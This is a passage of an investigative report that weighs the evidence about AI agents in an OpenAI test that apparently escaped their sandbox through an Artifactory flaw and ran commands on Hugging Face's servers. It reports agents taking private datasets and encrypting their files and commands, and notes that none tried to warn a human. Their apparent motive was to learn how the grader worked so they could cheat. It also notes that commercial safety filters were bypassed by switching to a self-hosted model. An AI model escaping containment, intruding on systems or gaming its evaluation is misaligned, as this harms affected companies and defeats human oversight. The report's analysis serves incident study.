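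GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and about 5% of the agents involved ran on it. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected one. A model from another developer would have been more independent, though it could have made the same kinds of mistake. The investigators also say that without AI they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

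Hugging Face used another developer's model, GLM-5.2, only after the safety filters of leading commercial providers blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The company says the work took hours instead of days. The agents had encrypted many of their files and commands, and according to Schneier's extract, the model helped decipher most of them. In its disclosure, Hugging Face doesn't say how often the model was wrong.

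### Conclusions that rest on one record or two

The transcripts and the message board count as one record here, since OpenAI held both.

| Conclusion | Evidence | Independent records |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers | Hugging Face's logs; OpenAI's transcripts and board | Two |
| They worked through a sandbox on Modal | Logs that Hugging Face recovered there; OpenAI's records | Two |
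| The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July | Hugging Face's logs; OpenAI's transcripts | Two |
| About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack | OpenAI's transcripts and board | One |
| The agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | OpenAI's records | One, with some outside support |
| The agents accessed no customer content beyond five datasets | Hugging Face's logs | One |
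| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked | OpenAI's transcripts | One |
| No agent tried to warn a human | OpenAI's transcripts | One |

Hugging Face's timeline also describes how the agents got out of OpenAI's test environment, but it isn't an independent source for that stage because it cites OpenAI's blog post. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, provides some outside support. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, links to JFrog's release notes, which credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. The notes are evidence that Artifactory had serious flaws, but not that the agents used any particular one.

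Hugging Face's statements from before 20 July are better independent evidence than its later ones. It published the full timeline on 27 July, after the companies had begun to exchange information. Its 16 July disclosure had already described how the intrusion began and how it spread through several internal clusters over a weekend, and had mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events.

Hugging Face couldn't have established some facts alone, such as the number of agents. Its timeline refers throughout to "the agent", but OpenAI's records show hundreds. Many of them worked through the same sandbox, and from outside they could easily have looked like one intruder.

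The claim about customer content is harder to confirm because it depends on the absence of other log entries. OpenAI's report describes agents downloading private files related to the tests, which fits Hugging Face's account but doesn't show that the agents took nothing else. To show that, Hugging Face's logs would have to cover every way of reading customer data, including on machines where the agents had root access.

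The accounts differ most on the agents' motive. Schneier quotes Hugging Face's view that they were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI describes the motive in much the same way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the grader worked so that they could fool it. Wijk's team had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model marked 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' runs. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it picked the grader for about 60 and solutions or runs for about 30.

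Hugging Face had to infer the motive from what the agents took, and files of solutions or past runs would have been useful for either purpose. The transcripts are better evidence because they contain reasoning from before the act, although a model's stated reasoning can leave out the real cause. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and they admit that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. It seems safe to say that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. The 60–30 split is much less certain, because one of the models under investigation produced it in a single reading of records that OpenAI held.
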